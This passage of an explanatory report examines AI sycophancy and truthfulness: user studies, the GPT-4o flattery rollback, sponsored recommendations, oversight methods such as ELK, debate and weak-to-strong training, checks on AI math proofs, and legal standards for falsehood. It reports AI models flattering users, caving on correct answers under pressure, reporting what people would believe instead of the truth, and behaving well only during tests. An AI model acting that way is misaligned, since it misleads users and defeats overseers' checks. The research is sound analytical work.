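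On average, people rated the accuracy-first version 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version. The two flattering versions did no better than the ordinary one, which fits Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that people gained nothing from extra sycophancy. The two studies suggest that users like roughly the amount of agreement they already get and dislike getting noticeably less.

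But people had little chance to reward accuracy here, since the topics were matters of opinion. The instructions also changed both the model's tone and its willingness to disagree, so Naveed and Fain can't tell which lowered the ratings. If tone was the cause, a developer could make the same independent judgment more welcome by having the model express it more kindly.

Another 198 people wrote emails, such as a complaint about receiving the wrong headphones, and got feedback from one of the four versions. Those with the accuracy-first version added about 15 words to their drafts on average, compared with about 9 for the ordinary version. An AI grader found no clear difference in the quality of the finished emails, so a customer who judged the AI by the result would have had no reason to prefer the accuracy-first version. The emails may have been too simple for better advice to make a difference.

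Ratings and stated intentions are also weak evidence of what people do. The four groups in the discussion study had conversations of about the same length, even though their ratings differed. Researchers would need records of ordinary use to find out whether people come back to an AI that flatters them. Providers have these records, but outsiders rarely see them.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had such records when it changed ChatGPT in April 2025. The company published two accounts of what went wrong, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

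OpenAI had already been training GPT-4o with several rewards, including for answers that were correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

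A small change in how rewards are weighted can change which answer scores higher. Suppose, with invented figures, that a true answer scores 1 for correctness and 0.6 for approval, while a pleasing falsehood scores 0 and 0.9. If approval makes up 70% of the total reward, the true answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.63. If it makes up 80%, the falsehood scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. A developer who tested several small changes separately could miss that, combined, they make the falsehood score higher.

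The new version did well on OpenAI's usual tests. The company also tried it on a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on different groups of people, and the results suggested that they liked it. Some of the experts who try out new models by hand thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone. People at OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests used to decide whether to release a model measured it. OpenAI weighed the experts' impressions against the positive results and released the update because users seemed to like it.

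The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal data that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night as a quick fix, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Besides complimenting users, the withdrawn version had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

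Both sides can cite this episode. The company released a worse product despite its experts' doubts because a small group of users liked it, as the pessimists would expect. Then a much larger group objected, and the company reversed its decision in four days. The quick reversal supports the optimists, but the flattery was unusually easy to notice.

### Usage and attachment

Later reporting gave commercial pressure a larger role. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI's leaders received messages in March 2025, a month before the update, from people describing incredible conversations with a chatbot. They said it understood them as nobody else had.

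The newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the model, but OpenAI overruled them when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. In its own account, which sounds less commercial, OpenAI mentions that testers liked the update. The Decoder adds that the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become a key measure of ChatGPT's success.

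The investigation also identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases can't show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis or how many people it helped.

OpenAI has since made ChatGPT safer, and varunprajan, in *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*, quotes Kashmir Hill's observation that people used it less as a result. This is more direct evidence of a commercial cost than any rating in an experiment. How to interpret it depends on whose use fell, because some of the lost use may have been conversations that OpenAI wanted to prevent.

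A newspaper report quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* traces GPT-4o's popularity to its training. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on which ones they preferred. Early versions trained heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. Some employees warned against overusing the choices, but engineers kept relying on them for later updates because users liked GPT-4o so much. If the report is right, OpenAI could see from its own data that a model had become more popular without becoming much more capable.

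Some flattery may also have been deliberate. According to The Decoder, former Microsoft manager Mikhail Parakhin claimed that developers trained models to flatter after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personalities. OpenAI describes the April update as a mistake. Both could be true, since a company might want a model to be tactful and accidentally train it to flatter too much.

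Some users remained loyal to GPT-4o after OpenAI replaced it. When the company announced that it would retire the model on 13 February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day. Fortune (2026) put that at about 100,000 people, based on an estimated 100 million daily users. That daily figure looks low for a service with hundreds of millions of weekly users, so the number of GPT-4o users could be several times higher. These users complained that they could not connect with the newer GPT-5.2 in the same way, partly because OpenAI had added safeguards to discourage the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o.

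Their attachment was strong, but they were a tiny share of ChatGPT's users. They also weren't asking for the version withdrawn in April 2025, which OpenAI had already replaced with a more balanced one. They seem to have missed a feeling of closeness, which a model that got its facts right could still provide. Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments on warmth suggest that developers would have to work to keep both closeness and accuracy.

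### Advertising

Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing for it. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million subscribers, or about one subscriber for every 18 users. It also cites a survey in which 57% of language model users had used the models to find information about products and services. Advertising is an obvious way to earn money from users who don't subscribe, and people asking what to buy are the audience advertisers most want.

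OpenAI and Microsoft both promise to keep sponsored content separate from their assistants' ordinary answers and not to let it influence those answers, according to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026). The same paper cites evidence that people can overlook a sponsored recommendation in a chatbot's answer even when it is labeled. Senator Edward Markey has questioned seven large AI companies about their safeguards and introduced a bill that would ban chatbot advertising to minors.

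The promises don't remove the provider's incentive to keep people talking, but banning advertising would have a drawback too. *Monetizing Intelligence* models a provider that uses advertising income to improve its service. In one example, a moderate cap on advertising left users about 55% better off than the loosest cap did, and about 18% better off than a total ban did. The exact figures depend on the example's assumptions, but a total ban isn't automatically best for users, because the provider may respond by offering a poorer free service.

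Whether people recognise an advertisement depends on its design. *LLMAdBench* (2026) keeps the question, the answer and the advertisement the same, and compares people's preferences for where the advertisement goes and whether it has a label. The researchers suggest that an advertisement inside the answer may read more smoothly without a label but feel intrusive with one. If so, a provider that relied on users' ratings would have a reason to make its advertising harder to notice.

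Other experiments test whether a model with a sponsor will recommend the sponsor's product. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four earlier experiments with twelve models. When the researchers added a request of about thirty tokens to the user's message, the preference for sponsored products disappeared in every model. As the title suggests, users can protect themselves by asking for the options in a table, where a worse or more expensive product is easier to spot.

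This is encouraging, because the models could still compare the products fairly when a user asked them to. But a shopper won't think to ask unless she suspects a bias. The defence also didn't work for harmful sponsored products, which the researchers single out as the case that matters for policy. These experiments test what a model does when it has a reason to favour a sponsor, so they don't show that OpenAI or Microsoft has broken its promise.

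### The owner's opinions

A company's owner may want its chatbot to give particular answers for reasons other than money. Critics often raise this concern about Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and began publishing them. The blogger varunprajan is less charitable and describes Grok as having dials for such subjects, including one for praising Musk.

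Publishing the instructions lets outsiders notice later changes, but it doesn't reveal opinions that a company has trained into a model, which nobody can read in the same way.

### Whether newer models flatter less

After withdrawing its update, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release and would hold back a model that behaved badly, even if users liked it. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2025) doubted there was an easy fix and thought the whole industry had the same problem.

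Cheng's data allow a rough comparison of two generations of OpenAI's models. On requests for personal advice, GPT-5 openly approved of the user in 39% of its answers, compared with 19% for GPT-4o. The gap arose because GPT-5 took a clear side much more often. When they did take a side, both models approved of the user about 91% of the time. On descriptions of harmful or dishonest acts, GPT-5 openly approved in 4% of its answers, compared with 15% for GPT-4o.

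More recently, Naveed and Fain gave the four versions of GPT-5.4-mini several standard tests, in addition to their studies with people. In one test, the model answered questions from TruthfulQA while a simulated user repeatedly pressed it to accept a different answer. In another, the researchers gave it each side of the same conflict separately and counted how often it told both people they had done nothing wrong.

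| Instructions | General knowledge | TruthfulQA after repeated pushback | Told both sides they were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 53.0% | 81.9% | 19.4% |
| None about manner | 54.3% | 59.6% | 24.6% |
| Support the user, criticise gently | 53.6% | 44.7% | 40.7% |
| Agree with the user | 53.6% | 8.7% | 62.7% |

All four versions did about equally well on the general knowledge test, where nobody pressed them, so the differences under pressure reflect how readily each gave way rather than how much it knew. Most of the changed answers came early in the conversation. The version told to agree had abandoned its answer on 86% of the questions by the second turn.

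Milder tests would have missed most of this. When a user suggested a wrong answer or asked whether the model was sure, even the most agreeable version wrongly changed its answer at most about 15% of the time. A developer who tested only one challenge could conclude that a model was fairly steady when a more persistent user would soon get it to change correct answers.

When a user said she really liked a piece of writing or mathematical work, the ordinary version also gave more positive feedback in about 95% of the comparisons where the grader found a difference. With the accuracy-first instructions, this fell to 65%.

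GPT-5.4-mini is a small model, and OpenAI's leading models may be better at keeping to a correct answer when challenged. But OpenAI released it well after promising to test for sycophancy, and without special instructions it was still easy to pressure into abandoning a correct answer. This agrees with Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison of models from eight companies.

The results also qualify the experts' pessimism. The accuracy-first instructions raised the model's score under pressure by 22 points without any new training, so a provider that wanted a steadier chatbot could get much of the improvement almost immediately. In the discussion study, the same instructions lowered satisfaction by about 0.6 points out of 5. A company that can reduce sycophancy this easily but doesn't may be more worried about its ratings than about technical difficulty.

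### Which customers reward accuracy

People who ask an AI about their own conduct mostly reward agreement. They rate it as better advice, and the experiments found no sign that they would penalise an AI for withholding criticism. Ratings don't reliably reveal harm either. Anthropic examined 1.5 million conversations with its Claude models and found cases in which the AI had undermined people's ability to make their own decisions. The Decoder reports that users had initially rated such conversations favourably.

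People do object to blatant flattery, as OpenAI discovered in April 2025. This limits how sycophantic a popular chatbot can be, but still allows far more sycophancy than is compatible with accuracy. In these studies, the ordinary models were already more agreeable than the accurate alternative, and people were content with them.

The customers most likely to reward accuracy are those who can check the result, such as software companies that run the code they buy. None of these experiments followed such companies as they chose between providers, so the claim that they reward accuracy still rests mainly on their incentives. But developers do measure correctness as well as popularity. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5, it said the system chooses between a fast model and a slower, more careful one. OpenAI trains that choice on which answers users prefer, when users switch models, and how often the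 answers are correct. Customers who care about correctness have some influence on the product they share with everyone else when correctness can be measured.

A provider could also serve the large minority who preferred a neutral or challenging chatbot after trying all three, without changing what everyone else gets. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would let people choose among several default personalities. That would make candour available to anyone who wants it, but it would also let people who prefer flattery ask for more of it.

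## How to check answers from a system that knows more than its judges

Suppose an expert answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, an AI system answers 70% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the expert is right about 63% of the time, so her objection is a good reason to doubt the system. If the system improves to 99%, she is right in only about 4% of their disagreements.

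Training on her approval then favours the wrong system. If she approves only answers that match her own view, a system that is always right wins her approval 80% of the time, while one that works out what she believes and repeats it wins her approval every time. The further a system gets ahead of the experts, the less you can learn from their agreement about whether it is truthful.

Besides comparing an answer with their own opinion, experts can look for the weakest step in its argument or wait to see what happens. Proposals for checking a system that knows more than its judges either help the judges make such checks or avoid relying on their judgment.

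### Two reporters with the same score

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system protects the diamond by operating the building's machinery. It predicts what the security camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond while the camera still shows it in place.

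To predict that video, the system must somehow represent the tampering. The developers therefore add a component called the reporter to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases simple enough that people are sure of the answer, and they hope it will still answer truthfully in harder ones.

Two different reporters would do well in this training. The "direct translator" puts the system's own representation of the diamond's location into words. The "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and outputs that.

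| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | "It's there" | "It's there" | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | "It's gone" | "It's gone" | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view, then tapes a photo over the lens | The theft, then an obvious photo | "It's gone" | "It's gone" | Yes |
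| A thief feeds the camera a perfect false image and takes it | The diamond | "It's gone" | "It's there" | No |

If people label 10,000 simple cases correctly, the direct translator and the human simulator both get a perfect score, so training does not favour the direct translator, which is the honest one. If people label 50 of those cases wrongly, training favours the human simulator, because it copies all 50 mistakes and still gets a perfect score, while the direct translator is marked wrong on each.

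In an Astral Codex Ten joke about where this leads, someone asks a language model for a superintelligent insight. The model calculates what he is most likely to believe and answers that his outgroup causes all problems, which delights him.

Installing more cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on it. A sufficiently capable system might find plans that fool all the cameras, and people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system meant to guard it. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal that compares pairs of situations in which the video is identical but the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. The human simulator has to give the same answer to both because it reports what people would believe from the video, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. However, a reporter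 could also earn that reward by changing its wording based on an irrelevant hidden detail, while still telling people what they would have believed.

The vault is a thought experiment. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so they rejected any method if they could describe one plausible way for it to fail. Their argument shows that a perfect score on checkable questions doesn't guarantee honesty on the rest, but it can't show how often real training would produce the human simulator.

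### Proofs that a computer can check

A computer can check a formal proof written in a language such as Lean, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. If the proof passes, the theorem is true, even if no human could have found the proof or can follow it.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model, on 372 groups of mathematical results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was including Lean versions of many of the proofs and would add more. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

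The rest depended on human readers, and problems soon appeared. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used. OpenAI revised another 14, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. The 17 manuscripts withdrawn or revised within a day were a little over 2% of the collection. The eventual error rate could be much higher or lower, since nobody could have read most of the manuscripts carefully by then.

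In February, OpenAI tried ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof, and it acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. Experts can review ten proofs far more easily than several hundred. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said that OpenAI had published about half of the October results without full verification.

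Some experts could not judge the manuscripts at all. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) describes a senior mathematician who found a paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible and would have rejected it as a journal editor. The article's writer, also a mathematician, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, about the results, and it called at least one of the best-known ones "a serious hallucination". That verdict alone can't show whether the older model found a real error or failed to follow a correct proof.

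Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that he also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. That would help readers estimate how much to trust the unchecked results, which deserve more confidence if the model reliably flags its failures than if it too readily labels its attempts as successful.

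Even when a proof passes in Lean, the argument in the accompanying paper may be wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to turn a faulty proof of a true statement into Lean. The statement was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0 when the right value is 1. The model produced a valid Lean proof using the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the check succeeded even though the written argument was wrong.

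Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's most famous result, its September proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in a finite time. At one point the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function. The closest Lean result uses five, which makes it weaker, and comes from a different calculation. They don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

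Lean can therefore establish that a theorem is true without establishing that the system's explanation is correct. That is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem holds, provided people have checked that the formal statement means what they think it does. A mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the written paper still has to check that step. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can translate every mathematical text faithfully into a formal language, but this doesn't prevent people from checking a particular paper.

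Outsiders sometimes can't check an answer because it hasn't been published. On 26 October OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of modern physics, is mathematically sound enough to "exist". Hindustan Times reports that the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it, so for now the public again has to rely on expert approval.

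### Waiting for the outcome

People can also check a forecast without understanding how the system made it. They write down the probability, wait for the outcome and calculate the score. Researchers used this method to show that AI now roughly matches the best human forecasters. In Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Lukas Finnveden expect forecasting to be one of the easier areas for building trustworthy AI tools, because a good tool can build a track record that anyone can read.

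Many outcomes come too late to help check an answer. Testing a model trained only on old text avoids the wait, but only works for questions whose outcomes are already known.

Outcomes can also mislead if people measure them badly, even when nobody's approval shapes the forecasts. In the vault example, the forecast "the camera will show the diamond" comes true if a thief hacks the camera to show it. Similarly, a system trained to forecast a hospital's reported infections learns to predict only the records, which reflect under-reporting as well as infections. If managers use its forecasts to choose between policies, they may choose the one that most discourages staff from reporting.

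A forecast can also change the event it predicts. If a highly trusted system predicted that a bank would fail, customers might withdraw their money and make it fail. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden think AI forecasters would have to be very trusted before this became a serious problem.

The score also covers only the number, not the reasons given for it. A system could give an accurate 70% and support it with reasons made up to suit the reader, much as a valid Lean proof can accompany a faulty paper.

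### Letting two models argue

Debate is meant to help the judge spot errors. Two copies of a strong model argue for different answers, and each gains by exposing the other's errors. A judge who could not find the flaw in a long argument may recognise it when an opponent points it out.

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested whether debate between language models helps less-informed judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The questions were about stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. The debaters could quote from the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. A weaker language model acting as judge improved from 48% to 76%. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate. In Wen and colleagues'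 experiments, a single model with no opponent learned to convince people, and they accepted more of its errors.

But the judges' only handicap was that they had not read the story. Someone judging a system that surpasses experts may have all the evidence and still not understand it. In the same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used weaker models to judge stronger ones on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics. Debate worked better than a single adviser that might be arguing for the wrong answer. But when the judge already had the same information as the debaters, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

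In a 2025 study by Salman Rahman and colleagues, judges with strong beliefs of their own assessed claims about Covid-19. They were about ten percentage points more accurate after an AI debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser. Sceptics improved, which is encouraging, but they most needed correcting and gained only about a third as much as people who already held mainstream views.

Debate also becomes less reliable as the gap in ability widens. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) had weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games and measured the gap with chess-style Elo ratings. At a gap of 400 points, the stronger side would win about 91% of ordinary contests. The overseer succeeded 9–14% of the time in three of the games and about 52% of the time in the debate game, which is still a poor basis for trust.

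A dishonest debater can also hide an error in an argument too long for anyone to check. If one of a hundred steps is wrong and the judge can examine only five at random, she has a 5% chance of finding it. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong without being able to find the faulty step. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proved that a modified form of debate lets the honest side win without needing far more computing power than the dishonest one. Their proof assumes that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the individual steps, an assumption that may not hold for a real argument.

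Listeners in the 2026 persuasion experiments heard only one side and hardly noticed false claims, so judges will probably rely heavily on the opponent to catch them. Forethought recommends experiments to find out which kinds of argument help people reach the truth in areas that are hard to verify. The aim is for people to believe an AI's claim only when it comes with an argument they can break into parts and spot-check.

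### Training a strong model on a weaker judge's answers

Another approach is to accept that the judge will make mistakes and hope that the model won't copy them. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They used a small model in place of the human judge to label examples, some of them wrongly, and then trained a much larger model on the labels.

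They measured success by how much of the gap between the two models the training closed:

(strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model).

Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time, and the large model would be right 90% of the time if trained on correct labels. If the large model reaches 78% when trained on the small model's labels, it has closed 18 of the 30 points, or 60% of the gap. If it copied all the small model's answers, including the mistakes, it would stay at 60% accuracy and close none of the gap.

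In the best-known result, GPT-4 was trained on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2 and performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The training encouraged GPT-4 to keep its own answer when it was confident and the label differed. This can work because a large model may already represent the right answer, while the weaker model's mistakes follow no pattern that is easy for it to learn. The results were much weaker for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

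Human mistakes may be easier to copy than GPT-2's, as Burns and colleagues recognised. A model trained on an enormous amount of human writing has learned a great deal about what people believe, so it may learn to answer with what a person would say as easily as with what is true. If it learns the first rule, it becomes the human simulator, and training it to rely on its confident answers will only reinforce that rule.

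*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) describes a way to train a model without any human labels. The method searches for a set of logically consistent answers that the model can predict from one another, then trains the model on them. When the task was to tell from a piece of writing whether its author was a man or a woman, the method was about 80% accurate, compared with about 60% for people. This is good evidence that developers can draw out an ability that human labels would have limited.

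However, the method finds whichever idea is most prominent in the model, and it failed when the researchers wanted it to learn an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun. Widely shared human beliefs are also consistent with one another. If a model in 2000 had absorbed a coherent set of mistaken beliefs about ginkgo, a search for consistency could well have settled on them.

### Whether honesty carries over

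Most of these methods rely on the hope that a system that learns to be honest where people can check its answers will stay honest where they can't. Researchers can test this only indirectly, with questions whose answers they know but keep out of the training.

One of the closest tests is *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, by Alex Mallen and colleagues (2023). They trained models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the question and to make systematic mistakes when the name Bob appeared. They then trained a simple detector, or probe, to read the right answer from the model's internal activity. The best kind of probe often identified the right answer even when the model gave Bob's wrong one. It recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts in how well true statements could be separated from false ones, and 75% on questions harder than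 those used to train the probe.

The ability to report the truth partly carried over from easy questions to hard ones. But the researchers had deliberately made the model dishonest with a little extra training, which probably left its knowledge easy to find. A model that had learned over a long time to say what people believe might represent the truth in a form the probe would miss.

Joshua Clymer and colleagues got less encouraging results in another 2023 study, *Generalization Analogies*. They trained reward models on one kind of task and tested them on another, for 69 such pairs. The reward models didn't reliably learn to judge whether an answer followed the instructions, and tended to prefer answers that resembled ordinary internet text. Methods that examined the models' internal representations did better but still often failed.

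Anthropic's later honesty training supports the more hopeful view, because it roughly doubled the rate of honest answers in situations the training had not covered. But none of the three studies tested questions that nobody could settle.

That limitation matters most if a model behaves differently when nobody can check. If it gives a convenient falsehood on a random 1% of questions, a random sample of 300 answers has a 95% chance of including at least one, but if it does so only on questions that nobody can check, checking more answers won't help. The human simulator behaves this way without any intention to deceive, because its answers are wrong only where people's beliefs are wrong.

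A better test uses questions that people can't settle now but will be able to settle later. Researchers could train a model only on problems that ordinary mathematicians can grade, ask it how confident it is in proofs they can't follow, and then have Lean check those proofs. OpenAI's unformalised manuscripts would suit this, though a proof that nobody manages to formalise isn't necessarily wrong. In medicine, the model could forecast the results of trials that are still running. Success would be good evidence that honesty carries over to harder questions of the same kind, but weaker evidence about moral or historical questions, which people may never settle.

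### Trusting the right system

Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden argue that building these systems will eventually be easier than getting people to trust the right ones and keeping them accurate where accuracy is hard to verify. AI is taking over more research and software development, so anyone with enough computing power may soon be able to build a strong tool for finding out what is true.

Forethought worries that early trust will be hard to reverse. It calls this "trust lock-in" and considers it the central danger for tools that track misinformation. People use tools they trust, and that use leads others to trust them too. A mediocre tool that became popular early could recommend itself and criticise its rivals, and its users would have little reason to look elsewhere. Building a good misinformation tracker now takes editorial judgment and knowledge of the subject, which responsible groups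 tend to have. Once AI can do that work, a group with an agenda will need only computing power to build one.

They are most worried about accuracy in conceptual research, such as philosophy. People find it hard to tell whether an explanation has clarified a question or merely satisfied them, so training on what they find helpful could reward persuasion. If developers use AI to judge the answers instead, they need to know whether errors shrink or accumulate from one generation to the next. To use invented figures, if each new system removes half of its predecessor's errors and adds errors on 1% of questions, the error rate will settle at 2%. If it removes none and adds the same 1%, the rate will rise by 20 percentage points over twenty generations.

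The mathematics manuscripts support part of the argument. The average result took roughly as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, but weeks later mathematicians were still working out which results to believe. People also formed opinions about the release well before the checking was done. Michael Douglas of Harvard University hailed "a new era", while the Association for Human Mathematics asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

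The prediction that building will become easy assumes that AI can do this kind of research well, but the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in 2026 could not. Trust and accuracy are also harder to separate than the argument suggests. A public record could largely solve both problems in forecasting, because people can see which tool has been right, but in philosophy people can't identify which tool to trust without first solving the problem of verification.

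Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden still think people who worry about lock-in should build and promote tools early. Some tool will get the advantage of being first, and if those people hold back, someone less careful may build it.

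## Rules and standards that could make falsehood costly

A provider loses little from a false answer that no customer notices. Courts, regulators and marketplaces could change that by making falsehoods expensive even when customers like them. Existing law already does this in some cases, mostly when a falsehood harms a particular person or a company misdescribes its own product.

### What the law already covers

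In the United States, consumer protection law bans deceptive business practices, and a regulator usually doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. Some early AI cases were about companies' claims about their products. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold AI summaries of patients' records to hospitals. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the attorney general thought was probably wrong.

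A business can also be liable for what its chatbot tells a customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay a bereaved man about C$800 because its chatbot had wrongly told him he could claim a discount after his flight.

Defamation law protects people from false statements that damage their reputation, but the person suing generally has to show that the defendant was at fault. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist hadn't believed the answer and ChatGPT carried warnings about errors. The ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and the host might have had a stronger case if the journalist had believed the claim.

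Flattery is harder to fit into these categories. In December 2025 dozens of state attorneys general sent a letter warning OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and other companies that sycophantic and delusional answers might break state law. They asked for independent audits and for tests before release. The companies could dispute the letter's reading of the law, since it isn't a court ruling.

None of this helps the woman who takes ginkgo very much. If a supplement company's own chatbot promised that ginkgo would protect her from dementia, a regulator could treat that as deceptive advertising. But a general chatbot that tells her the same thing defames nobody, and she would struggle to show that the answer harmed her.

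### Judging the statement, whatever the intention

Evans and colleagues proposed in 2021 that AI systems should be held to a separate standard based on what they state. Many laws against falsehood require an intention to deceive, which may be absent when an AI system misleads someone. The developer may want only more sales, and the system may barely represent the difference between true and false, but training can still favour falsehoods that increase them.

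A rule that required only honesty would leave a loophole. If training rewards a system for a false statement but punishes it for contradicting its own beliefs, the system can meet both demands by learning to represent the falsehood as true. A developer could even train a system this way deliberately. It is also hard to tell whether a system made of many parts is honest, just as a company can mislead the public through a spokeswoman who sincerely repeats what her colleagues know to be false.

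Evans and colleagues didn't want to start with a test of harm either. An investigator would have to trace what happened after each statement, and would miss people who never realised they had been deceived.

Their standard is to avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the time could feasibly have recognised as such. Evaluators therefore have to estimate how likely a statement is to be true, using everything now known, and then ask what a competent system could have worked out when it made the statement.

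Evaluators could answer the second part by comparing the system with others in the same position. Suppose an AI selling hats claims that they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one kind. If nearly every other sales system, given the same information, would have said something more accurate or admitted that it didn't know, the claim was negligent. Evaluators shouldn't excuse a system just because it is weak, since companies could then escape the rule by using weak systems.

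This comparison fails if every seller's AI has the same incentive to exaggerate. The evaluators could instead build their own benchmark systems to score statements for accuracy. A statement would be negligent if both the evaluators and the benchmark scored it below a set threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50% (all figures here are invented). After the ginkgo trial, the evaluators might give "ginkgo prevents dementia" 5% and the benchmark 10%, so a chatbot would be negligent to say it. In 2000, a benchmark that reflected the popular belief might have given it 60%, and the same statement would have been false but not negligent. The standard would rise as benchmarks improved, without anyone having to rewrite it.

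Many questions have no agreed answer. Evans and colleagues would penalise an AI for confidently saying that minimum wages do or don't reduce employment, for example, but would allow it to give its opinion with a suitable caveat. It could even suggest that the Earth is flat, provided it added that almost every scientist disagrees. They expect users to find constant caveats irritating and to prefer systems that use fewer. That may be too hopeful for health questions, where "may have some benefits" is vague enough to pass and, as the supplement studies found, is already common.

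They also think penalties should rise steeply with the severity of a falsehood. One way is to score each claim as

(1 − accuracy)^a,

where accuracy runs from 0 to 1 and a larger a gives more weight to blatant falsehoods. With a at 1, ten half-truths with an accuracy of 0.5 count for 5 points, while one complete falsehood counts for 1. With a at 4, the half-truths together count for only about 0.6, so the complete falsehood is worse.

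The standard covers only false statements, so a chatbot could still quote the ginkgo review selectively. Evans and colleagues suggest that users ask follow-up questions. The woman could ask, "Would I change my mind about this if I spent a day reading the research?" A false "no" would be a negligent falsehood. Such questions broaden the protection the rule gives, but only for someone who already suspects that the answer left something out.

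### Tests before and after release

Evans and colleagues describe certifiers that would test a system against the standard before release, and adjudicators that would rule on statements people challenged afterwards.

Certification is of little use unless it tests a system extensively. If a system states a negligent falsehood in one answer in a thousand, at random, certifiers need about 3,000 test questions for a 95% chance of seeing one. Test conversations may also differ from real ones. A developer could train a system to behave well only during tests, as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to do, or release a different system from the one certifiers approved.

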